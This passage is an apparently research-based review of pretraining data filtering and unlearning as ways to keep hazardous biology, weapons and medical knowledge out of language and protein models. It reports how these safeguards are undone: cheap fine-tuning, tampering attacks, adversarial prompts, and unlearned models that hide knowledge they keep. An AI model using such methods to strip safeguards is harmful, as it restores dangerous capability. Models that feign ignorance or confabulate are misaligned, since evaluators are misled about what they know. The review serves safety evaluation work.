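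The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small gap remained because the best answers draw on both memory and the supplied text. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail the open-book test too, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

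An evaluator who finds correct details in an answer from a model whose safeguards have been removed needs to know whether the model had documents or a search tool before attributing those details to its training data. The test required finding a fact in an abstract, which is much easier than turning several papers into a workable plan. The experiment did not test whether a filtered model can make such a plan.

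Kyle O'Brien, the study's other lead author, no longer accepts its argument that a model with a search tool offers limited uplift because a person could use the same tool directly. In autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the argument had relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien knows how to program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. On this view, someone who already has the information may still gain a lot from a model that does the work.

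The example shows that a model can provide more than access to information. How far this applies to biology is less clear, because an agent can run a programming experiment entirely on a computer, while much biological work requires physical work in a laboratory. O'Brien also worries that the study painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies now treat the method as a robust solution.

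A commenter on an earlier post by O'Brien raised a different possibility, that a model might work out the missing knowledge from general science if asked indirectly. The experiment provides little evidence on this because both corrected tests score a model's immediate preference among fixed answers, without letting it reason step by step. These models would probably have reasoned poorly anyway. Current models reason far better, so the absence of a fact from their training data is weaker evidence that they cannot produce it.

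### Knowledge and propensity

The success with biology was surprising given earlier work. Two other groups had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguished knowledge from propensity to reconcile these results with their own. In their view, the two groups' explanation holds for propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, but not for precise scientific facts.

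They tested the part about propensities on two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from one of the earlier groups. One had trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. GPT-4o graded their replies to harmful requests, and a higher score means a more successful harmful reply:

| Condition | Unfiltered | Filtered for harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.16 | 0.00 |
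| One kind of adversarial prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Further training of all parameters | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The filtered model did better than the unfiltered model on plain requests, but it was more vulnerable to the adversarial prompts and no better after further training. It resisted two other kinds of attack, scoring 0.00 on both, but the unfiltered model resisted them almost as well, with scores of 0.01 and 0.08. The further training used 3,900 examples, while the biology filter still made a difference after 300 million tokens of training.

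This supports the distinction but doesn't settle it. The two halves of the comparison use models that differ in size, training and how their data was filtered, and the researchers caution against extending the result to large models. GPT-4o also scored willingness and correctness together, so a low score could mean either that the model refused or that it complied badly, which are the two outcomes the hypothesis needs to separate. A cleaner test would count how often a single model filtered for biology tries to answer and how often it is right.

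### Training on false information

Besides filtering out hazardous text, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. In the weak version, the details were wrong but would look plausible to a non-expert. In the strong version, references to school-level cell biology replaced much of the content and left the text partly nonsensical. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data of strongly filtered models.

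The false papers did not work. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly in later training, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, the papers gave no benefit and often raised the models' scores.

False papers should not teach a model correct answers unless the rewriting left some true statements in place. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helped them exploit the remaining shortcuts. If so, scores can rise even on the corrected tests without any added knowledge, and differences of a few points between filtered models mean little. The researchers also think that the false statements were inconsistent with one another. Claude rewrote each paper separately, so a protein might have one invented function in one paper and a different one in the next, which would leave no consistent falsehood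 for a model to learn.

The researchers tried something similar with the two small chat models, training them on cooperative but incorrect replies to harmful requests, which in effect deliberately teaches a model to confabulate. On plain requests, the unfiltered model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and the filtered model's from 0.00 to 0.27, even though GPT-4o, the grader, was instructed to give incorrect answers low marks. The models may have become more willing to answer and gotten some things right, or GPT-4o may have mistaken some plausible errors for correct information; the scores don't show which.

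### Ignorance without observed confabulation

According to EleutherAI, the biology models have had no post-training, do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves. They were never trained to refuse requests or to say "I don't know", so they had no refusals to remove. The study therefore covers only the first half of the question about models whose safeguards have been removed, which is whether filtering can leave a model without the facts.

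The evidence on that half is good for the knowledge that WMDP tests, in English-language models of this size. The unfiltered baseline was weak even for its size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the benchmark and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. A model that learns more from each document might pick up more from the few that a filter misses. WMDP is also a proxy benchmark, so a model that cannot answer its questions could still know something hazardous that they do not cover.

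The researchers did not grade free-form answers from the biology models, so the experiment does not directly show how a model without this knowledge responds to an open question. The closest evidence is the cloze test, where the strongly filtered model gave the highest probability to a wrong answer on 76% of the questions, compared with 64% for the unfiltered model. If the filtered model had to answer, it would probably be wrong most of the time, but the test did not let it abstain. At this scale, a reader of free-form answers from both models might find mistakes in most of them, and would have trouble telling which model had not been trained on the papers.

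## Filtering tests at other scales and in protein models

O'Brien and colleagues filtered one subject at one model size and did not grade free-form answers. Other researchers have run similar experiments on weapons-related text, medicine and viral proteins, with models of 8 million to 5 billion parameters. One team also had its filtered models answer open questions, which is the closest any of these studies came to showing how a model behaves when asked about a subject it never learned.

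### A small fall in an already low score

Anthropic published its own filtering test, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in August 2025 (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had scored as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of examples.

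In a pair of "medium" size, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code or prose. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction. Guessing scores 25%, so they compare how far each model was above chance:

(30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model kept about two-thirds of the margin. Correcting for guessing gives the same ratio but shows that both models could answer only a small share of the questions from knowledge, an estimated 11.6% for the unfiltered model and 7.7% for the filtered one.

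The filter almost certainly had some effect. If the ±0.4 points that Chen and colleagues attach to each score are independent standard errors, the drop of 2.9 points is about five times its own standard error. The size of the effect is less certain. On the same assumption, the 95% range for the reduction is about 22% to 44%. Even that range may be too narrow, because sampling error alone would be about 0.8 points for a single set of questions as long as the whole of WMDP, although some of it cancels when two models answer the same questions. The researchers also picked this filter setting from several they had tried, which may make the effect look slightly larger than it is.

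It is also unclear how much of the original margin came from knowledge. Some of it may have come from hints in the answer choices, which a filter can't remove. If hints added four points to each model's score, the part due to knowledge fell from 4.7 points to 1.8, a cut of 62%. The same two scores could therefore result from a filter that removed a third of the relevant knowledge or from one that removed most of it. The unfiltered model was also already near chance, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would affect a model that knew the subject well.

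A failure in the same experiment may be more useful to anyone judging a developer's claim to have filtered its data. Chen and colleagues first tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that were harmful. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers combined it with the small model in a two-step filter. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP instead of lower. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer could therefore report an excellent classifier and still release a model that had learned the subject it meant to filter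 out.

### Deleting words instead of documents

These filters delete whole documents, but a model can also learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject because the models they could train were too small to show any dangerous capability.

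The researchers first labelled the medical words in a sample of text based on which of a larger model's internal features each word activated. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to mark medical words in the rest of the training data. In the milder treatment, loss masking, the new model still reads the medical tokens but does not train on predicting them. The stricter treatment, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on data with whole medical documents deleted. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

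When token filtering and document filtering reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects.

The main result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model trained with token removal, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. A developer using unfiltered text could therefore reach the same error in predicting medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Such a large multiple can correspond to a much smaller difference in error, because prediction error falls very slowly as computation grows. If error fell with the 0.05 power of computation, for example, a factor of 7,000 would correspond to an error only 1.56 times as high.

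The 7,000-fold figure also seems to lie outside the range of the experiment. The largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the most compute-efficient amount of training text grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the largest model should have used about 900 times as much computation. A 7,000-fold slowdown would make the largest filtered model worse at predicting medical text than the smallest unfiltered one, so the figure presumably comes from extending a trend line. Part of the gap may also come from vocabulary. A model that has never read the word "catheter" will predict it badly whatever else it knows, so the exam results are better evidence of knowledge.

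Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters when they removed text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. However, they trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which help with any subject, while a larger one goes on to learn the subject itself. A filtered model has no other text to learn the subject from.

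Filtered models still improve with size, only more slowly than unfiltered ones, so a large filtered model may know more about the removed subject than a small one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a great deal from the few examples a filter misses.

Missing some of the hazardous data weakens filtering even in small models. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, so the filter could not remove hazardous data from that half. The resulting models predicted the removed subjects about as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training.

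### How filtered models answer medical questions

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat and gave them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. Compared with the unfiltered model, the models with token filtering were about four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct. (The chart caption instead gives factors of about three for relevance and coherence and up to 20 for correctness.) The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on non-medical instructions, so a general loss of writing ability does not explain their worse health answers.

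Correctness fell further than coherence, as one would expect from confabulation. If the scores are shares of answers and every correct answer is also coherent, the share of coherent answers that were correct fell by a factor of 2.5, or almost seven using the figures in the caption.

Most of the bad answers were obviously wrong. One began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and ended by repeating the word "bacteria". Another listed a red eye among the causes of a red eye. But some were fluent, such as the statement that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. According to Rathi and Radford, the models could use medical terms that appeared in the question but almost always used them wrongly.

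This is fairly direct evidence that a model without knowledge of a subject can invent answers about it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because none of the three grading criteria measures abstentions. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the token filter had removed medical vocabulary along with the facts. Document filtering, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did, lowered the quality of the answers less. A large model trained on document-filtered data would still have most of the vocabulary and would write much better prose. Its inventions would probably look more like the answer about dry lips than the one about bone cysts, but the experiment did not include such a model.

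Rathi and Radford then trained the chat models to refuse health questions while answering other instructions normally. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and its refusals of other instructions did not noticeably increase. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions, possibly because the documents left in its training data still contained scattered medical words, so it had no clear boundary to learn.

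The researchers think that refusing was easy for the token-filtered models because they only had to distinguish words they had trained on from words they had not. The models' internal activity supports this. Simple classifiers could use it to separate medical from non-medical words almost as well as in the unfiltered models, but they had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease.

If this explanation is right, the models refused partly because the subject was unfamiliar. It would also mean that a model can have a usable signal of its own ignorance without acting on it. The same models presumably had that signal before the refusal training, when they answered the question about bone cysts anyway, and the training taught them to respond to it by declining. Removing the refusals might stop the models from acting on the signal and bring the made-up answers back, but Rathi and Radford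 did not test this.

### Removing viral proteins

Some biological AI models learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model trains by filling in hidden letters. Biologists use these models to estimate, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. Developers typically release them with open weights and few precautions. In Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 1.4% of biological models other than large language models have any safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

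Where safeguards exist, data filtering is one of the more common kinds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that developers have sometimes cited it to justify an open release. In October 2026, AISI and its collaborators published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which tests how well filtering works. The researchers trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each size on all the data and on versions with some or all viral proteins removed. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

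In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised prediction error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats (a logarithmic unit), meaning the models gave the correct hidden letter about 15% less probability on average (e^−0.161 ≈ 0.85). The narrowest filter removed one forty-second as many proteins but still raised the error by 0.102 nats, which lowered that probability by about 10%. On non-viral proteins, the change was below 1%.

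The researchers also tested two more practical skills. One was ranking mutations by their effect, scored by how well the ranking agrees with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The other was predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering out all viral proteins changed the scores on viral proteins as follows:

| Model size | Ranking mutations (correlation) | Predicting contacts (percentage points) |
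|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No significant change | −1.6 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.7 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.8 |

The effect of filtering grows with model size because the unfiltered models improve faster on the removed subject. Between the smallest and largest models, the unfiltered version gained 0.196 on ranking viral mutations, and the filtered version gained 0.071, about a third as much. On non-viral proteins, both versions gained 0.23.

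These averages combine very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses account for more than three-quarters of the damage to letter prediction in the largest model, and they are the only family whose mutation rankings clearly got worse. The unfiltered models were also best at predicting retroviral proteins. There was less ability for filtering to remove on families they predicted poorly, much as in Anthropic's near-chance model. The researchers trained only one model for each size and filter, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

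These results are hard to apply to text for several reasons. Databases label each protein with the organism it comes from, so a filter can find almost all the viral ones, while a text filter must infer what a document contains. Facts in text also turn up in paraphrase, in translation and in passing. Protein sequences have no real equivalent, but the closest is a similar protein from another organism, which is why the broadest filter removed relatives too. A large text model can also reason from one fact to another in its answer, while these protein models only assign probabilities and scores.

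### Confabulation without prose

A protein model of this kind cannot refuse or write "I don't know". It returns a probability for every letter and a score for every mutation, whatever it has learned, so users cannot judge what it has learned from the fact that it complies.

A protein model can still do something like abstaining by spreading its probability evenly. Suppose two models each give the correct amino acid at some position a probability of 5%. One gives 5% to each of the 20 amino acids, which expresses complete uncertainty. The other gives 90% to a wrong amino acid, which is much closer to confabulation. Both have the same prediction error at that position, −ln 0.05, or about 3 nats. The reported increases in error could therefore mean that filtering made the models less certain, made them confidently wrong, or did some of both. A calibration test would distinguish these cases.

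A user who asks for a ranking of mutations gets a complete list from best to worst, and it looks the same whether it agrees closely with laboratory results or hardly at all. The largest model with the broadest filter had a correlation of only 0.141 on viral proteins, but a user couldn't tell that from its output. Errors in text can be easier to spot, since a reader may well notice that bone cysts are not bacteria. However, the user can compare the ranking with published measurements for similar proteins, which is more straightforward than checking a page of technical prose.

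### Knowledge that a filter cannot separate

All these experiments depend on separating the subject to remove from the knowledge to keep. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier looks for words about medicine, which may not be the words that make a model good at it. Some influential text could pass through the filter because its connection to the subject is hard to see.

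The protein models show this kind of overlap clearly. The researchers took the largest model with the broadest filter and fine-tuned it on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so permitted data supplied only part of the missing ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, a separate study of filtered biological models, likewise suggests that signals relevant to misuse may already be present in a model despite the filter.

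Anthropic has also supported GRAM, a method that sorts knowledge during training instead of deleting text. It gives a model a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always trains the virology module and only sometimes the rest of the network. The developer can later delete the module, and Roland and colleagues found that this removed the subject about as well as filtering did. GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the data unlabelled, GRAM models predicted the removed subjects only as well as the unfiltered model had after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtered models.

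The method is still experimental, and Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. It also states that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, a problem that also applies to filtering.

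Because the filtered knowledge is entangled with general science, a safeguard-stripped model may give a correct answer even if the filter missed nothing. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove some of the general science too, and the model would lose legitimate uses.

### How hard the missing knowledge is to restore

The text experiments that compared filtering with unlearning agree that filtering is harder to undo, but they disagree about how much. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their document filters withstood more than ten times as much further training as the defences added afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Compared with a model that had gone through RMU, a leading unlearning method, the filtered models needed this much more text:

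| Type of filter | Text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Tokens, loss masking | 3 times |
| Tokens, removal | 13 times |

Document filtering had only a small advantage here. The two teams used different subject areas, filters and measures, and any of these could explain the difference in results. Rathi and Radford required models to fully recover their ability to predict medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tracked scores on hazardous biology questions. But in both studies, the unlearned models improved almost at once, while the filtered ones improved gradually.

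The studies also appear to conflict on whether larger filtered models resist retraining better. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, while in the protein study they needed more. Some of this conflict may come from measuring retraining as a share of original training. Every protein model trained on the same amount of data, but Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more, so that share could fall even if the absolute amount of retraining rose. Roland and colleagues found that larger models resisted better, but they used the same 0.5 million tokens of retraining text at every size. As they point out, this is a smaller fraction of the original training for larger models, so the trend may partly reflect a weaker test at larger sizes.

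The protein models were cheap to restore at every size, in absolute terms. Further training on the withheld proteins brought even the largest model up to the unfiltered model's level for $47 to $79 of computing time. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) therefore describes the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The researchers estimate that one retraining run like those in Deep Ignorance would cost about $50, although those runs did not fully restore the filtered text models to the baseline.

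Both estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. Viral proteins require little of this work because most of the sequences are in public databases, but hazardous text may be much harder to collect. The work matters less if somebody else has already retrained and published a model with its safeguards removed. Such a model might give correct answers on a subject that its original developer had successfully removed, so an evaluation of the original release would no longer apply to it.

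## Unlearning: knowledge hidden after training compared with knowledge never learned

A developer has to train a new model from scratch to filter out a subject. Unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result by altering an existing model, but tests published since 2024 show that the altered model usually retains what it learned about the subject. This can be hard to detect, because filtered and unlearned models may both score at chance on the removed subject and write nonsense about it.

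### How an unlearning method works

Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark together with an unlearning method that later papers call RMU. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads a text. The researchers collected text on the subject to be forgotten (for biology, scientific papers behind the benchmark's questions) and unrelated text from Wikipedia to be retained. They froze one copy of the model and trained another to minimise

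‖M(x_f) − (M₀(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖².

M and M₀ are the activations of the trained and frozen copies at one chosen layer, x_f is text to forget and x_r is text to retain. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their original values, in a direction *h* and by an amount that *c* controls. The second term keeps the activations on other text near their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

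In one version of the paper, *h* is the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it, so the training moves the model towards a novice's state. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes RMU as using a random direction instead. Either way, the training disrupts how the model processes a kind of text rather than targeting particular facts. Li and colleagues also found that changing three adjacent layers was enough, which leaves the rest of the network, and any facts stored there, unchanged.

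The method looked very successful. For the open model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the general MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues argued that the method did more than hide the knowledge superficially, because simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations could barely beat chance at picking out the right answers. They had designed the method for company-hosted models, where users cannot change the weights.

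### Tests that found the knowledge still in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began by defining removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the model's weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

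I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that never encountered the fact meets this condition. A model that has only learned to withhold the fact does not, because its weights still encode the answer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They applied unlearning to facts that give almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the held-out facts. Correct answers about them would therefore mean that the model had kept those facts all along and that retraining had only lifted a suppression covering both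 groups.

Deeb and Roger found that retraining brought back the held-out facts. They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU and training on incorrect answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, 88% of that would be 61.6%. Correcting both scores for guessing would put the recovered share of knowledge at 81%. In the same example, a model that had lost everything would still get a ratio of 36% by guessing.

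The researchers used invented people with random birthdays to check that retraining was not teaching the held-out facts. A model that had never seen any of these birthdays was retrained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, which is not far above chance.

Deeb and Roger got the opposite result with two of three unlearning methods when they first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning. The ratio was then below 35%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a model that had never learned the birthdays would produce about the same ratio. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Studies that teach a model new facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works.

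*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a smaller Llama model. After unlearning, the model's accuracy on the forgotten facts was 0%. After retraining on a tenth of those facts, its accuracy on the rest exceeded 60% in the most striking case.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning protects a model better than ordinary refusal training. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with a version of Zephyr-7B trained only to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. They then trained each model on a very small amount of harmless text that did not overlap with the benchmark. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

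| Protection | Before further training | After further training on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

The harmless text could not have taught the models the answers. Another test, which changed no weights, returned the RMU model to 64.7%. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, as refusal training does. NPO withstood the tests somewhat better than RMU but damaged general ability more.

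These results are consistent with the classifier test by Li and colleagues. Łucki and colleagues also found little trace of the answers in the RMU model's activations. RMU had disrupted the activations, which the classifiers used as input, but left most of the knowledge in the weights.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The table gives biology scores for five of them, with a rating out of 10 for each unlearned model's conversation.

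| Method | After unlearning | After the most effective recovery test | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

Every unlearning method that left the model usable lost more than 30 percentage points of its effect within 16 training steps (updates of the weights). Some of this retraining used biology papers, so it might have taught the model something, but 16 steps is very little training. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues had still not caught up with their unfiltered baseline after 10,000 steps on biology papers. The models and the size of each step differed, so the ratio of the two step counts means little, but those differences alone can't explain such a large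 gap.

TAR was the only method that resisted, but its model could hardly hold a conversation. Gradient difference damaged the model's writing just as badly without removing the knowledge.

### The same outputs with and without the knowledge

All these methods leave some difference between the unlearned model and one that never saw the data. Lee and colleagues tested whether making the two models' outputs match exactly would also remove the knowledge. They used small models, with the Korean language standing in for hazardous knowledge.

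Researchers trained one model on English and Korean text and a twin on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the twin's output probabilities on both languages until almost no difference remained. The bilingual model now behaved as if it had never seen Korean, but when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the twin. The same happened with multiplication and division in models that had learned arithmetic.

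Lee and colleagues also trained a third network, with random starting weights, to reproduce the twin's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the twin. The three models gave nearly identical outputs, so even a careful reading of their answers could not have identified the one that had retained a latent ability.

The third network suggests a way to make unlearning more durable. Distillation, which developers already use to make smaller, cheaper models, trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a fresh network. The fresh network also suppressed the unlearned skill, but relearned it far more slowly than the original model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This makes sense because the fresh network learns only from the original's outputs, so it can't pick up knowledge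 that stays in the original's weights without affecting those outputs.

Distillation takes much more computation than ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues reduced the computation by partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights instead of starting from random ones. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of perfect filtering in the small models, while using 60–80% as much computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The results on hazardous biology and cybersecurity were weaker. A 2-billion-parameter model resisted relearning better than before, but its MMLU score fell by almost 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

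### Unlearning research in 2026

The 2026 studies report progress, but none shows ordinary unlearning working as well as never training on the data. Hossain, Kowal and Tseng (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that the defences developers add after pretraining largely fail. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that resists relearning better than three older ones but still falls short of retraining without the data. Its relearning test used newly taught facts about fictional authors, and Deeb and Roger warn that on such material unlearning may look more effective than it is.

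Researchers also lack a full explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls the mechanism "poorly understood". The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reviews work that offers a partial explanation, which is that NPO leaves a model's weights at a narrow low point of the training objective, where even a small change in the weights can undo the unlearning.

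Methods that act during pretraining have done better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confined knowledge of a subject to chosen parameters as the model learned it, much as GRAM does, and the removal of that knowledge withstood further training. A developer has to plan for this before training starts, so it is more an alternative to filtering than a way to repair a finished model.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model can often work out a forgotten fact from related ones, a separate difficulty that would remain even if a method erased its target completely. For instance, a model that has lost someone's year of birth may still know that the person turned 30 in 1990. The paper proposes mapping the facts that support the target and removing the smallest set needed to prevent the model from inferring it. Filtering has the same weakness, because a model may infer a filtered-out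 fact from related ones left in the training data.

### What unlearned models write about the removed subject

Many unlearned models produce text that is obviously not an answer. Łucki and colleagues report that RMU models write gibberish when they detect a hazardous subject. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a model meant to forget a fictional person's email address, which replied "at at" when asked how fans could contact that person.

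The method in *BLADE* (2026) makes a model as uncertain as possible about the forgotten material, and the model sometimes responds with strings that are not language. The paper argues that such output is better than a plausible wrong answer, which could mislead a user, because obvious nonsense signals that the knowledge is absent. Plausible wrong answers can mislead, but the claim about nonsense is doubtful as a general rule. The gradient-difference model in the table above was barely fluent, and its biology score still returned to 67%.

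Unlearned models can also give fluent wrong answers. Łucki and colleagues found prompts that made the RMU model conversational again, but its replies to the benchmark's questions were "often incorrect and overconfident". Once the researchers bypassed the unlearning, the same model could score almost as well as the original on multiple-choice questions. Someone who read only its conversational replies would probably have concluded that it was making up answers because it lacked the knowledge. The description of these replies is qualitative, though, and the original model also got about a third of the multiple-choice questions wrong, so unlearning may not account for all of the errors.

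*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text. It warns that if researchers judge unlearning only by whether the right answer disappears, the model may start to confabulate, or it may refuse to answer while retaining the knowledge. The paper proposes treating knowledge suppression and teaching the model to decline as separate objectives.

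Developers can train an unlearned model to say "I don't know" about things it does know, so that reply is not necessarily abstention in this report's sense. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) therefore sets stricter conditions, under which a model should decline consistently when asked again and choose "I don't know" when a multiple-choice question offers it. If the model declines at first but asserts an answer after a simple follow-up, the first reply does not count as honest. These conditions can detect a model whose pretence of ignorance is easily exposed, but not one like Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, which behaved consistently and still had the skill.

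### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

An evaluator can't tell from a model's outputs whether knowledge is hidden or was never learned, so they have to train the model further and see how it changes. If its score on a subject rises quickly after training on unrelated text, or on other facts about the subject, the model probably had the knowledge already. If the score rises slowly, and only on questions the new text covers, the model is probably only now learning it. *Deep Ignorance* found the first pattern in its circuit-broken model and the second in its filtered ones.

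The speed at which a model regains an ability is, alone, a poor guide to whether the knowledge was hidden or never learned. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many recovery tests put new information into the model, so an evaluator may mistake teaching for recovery. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which a model has no information about the removed data but still acquires the ability in a single training step.

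In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), researchers trained small image-recognition networks on handwritten digits without ever showing them a 3. After the researchers refitted only the last layer on all ten digits, these networks recognised 95.3% of 3s, compared with 97.5% for the original network, which had seen 3s all along. They had learned enough about pen strokes from the other digits that a new one was easy to add. A second test, which compared each network's internal activity with the original's, did distinguish these networks from ones that had been trained on 3s and then made to unlearn them. The never-exposed networks scored 59% on average, while the unlearned ones scored at least 84%. Both tests would have been hard to interpret without the never-exposed networks for comparison.

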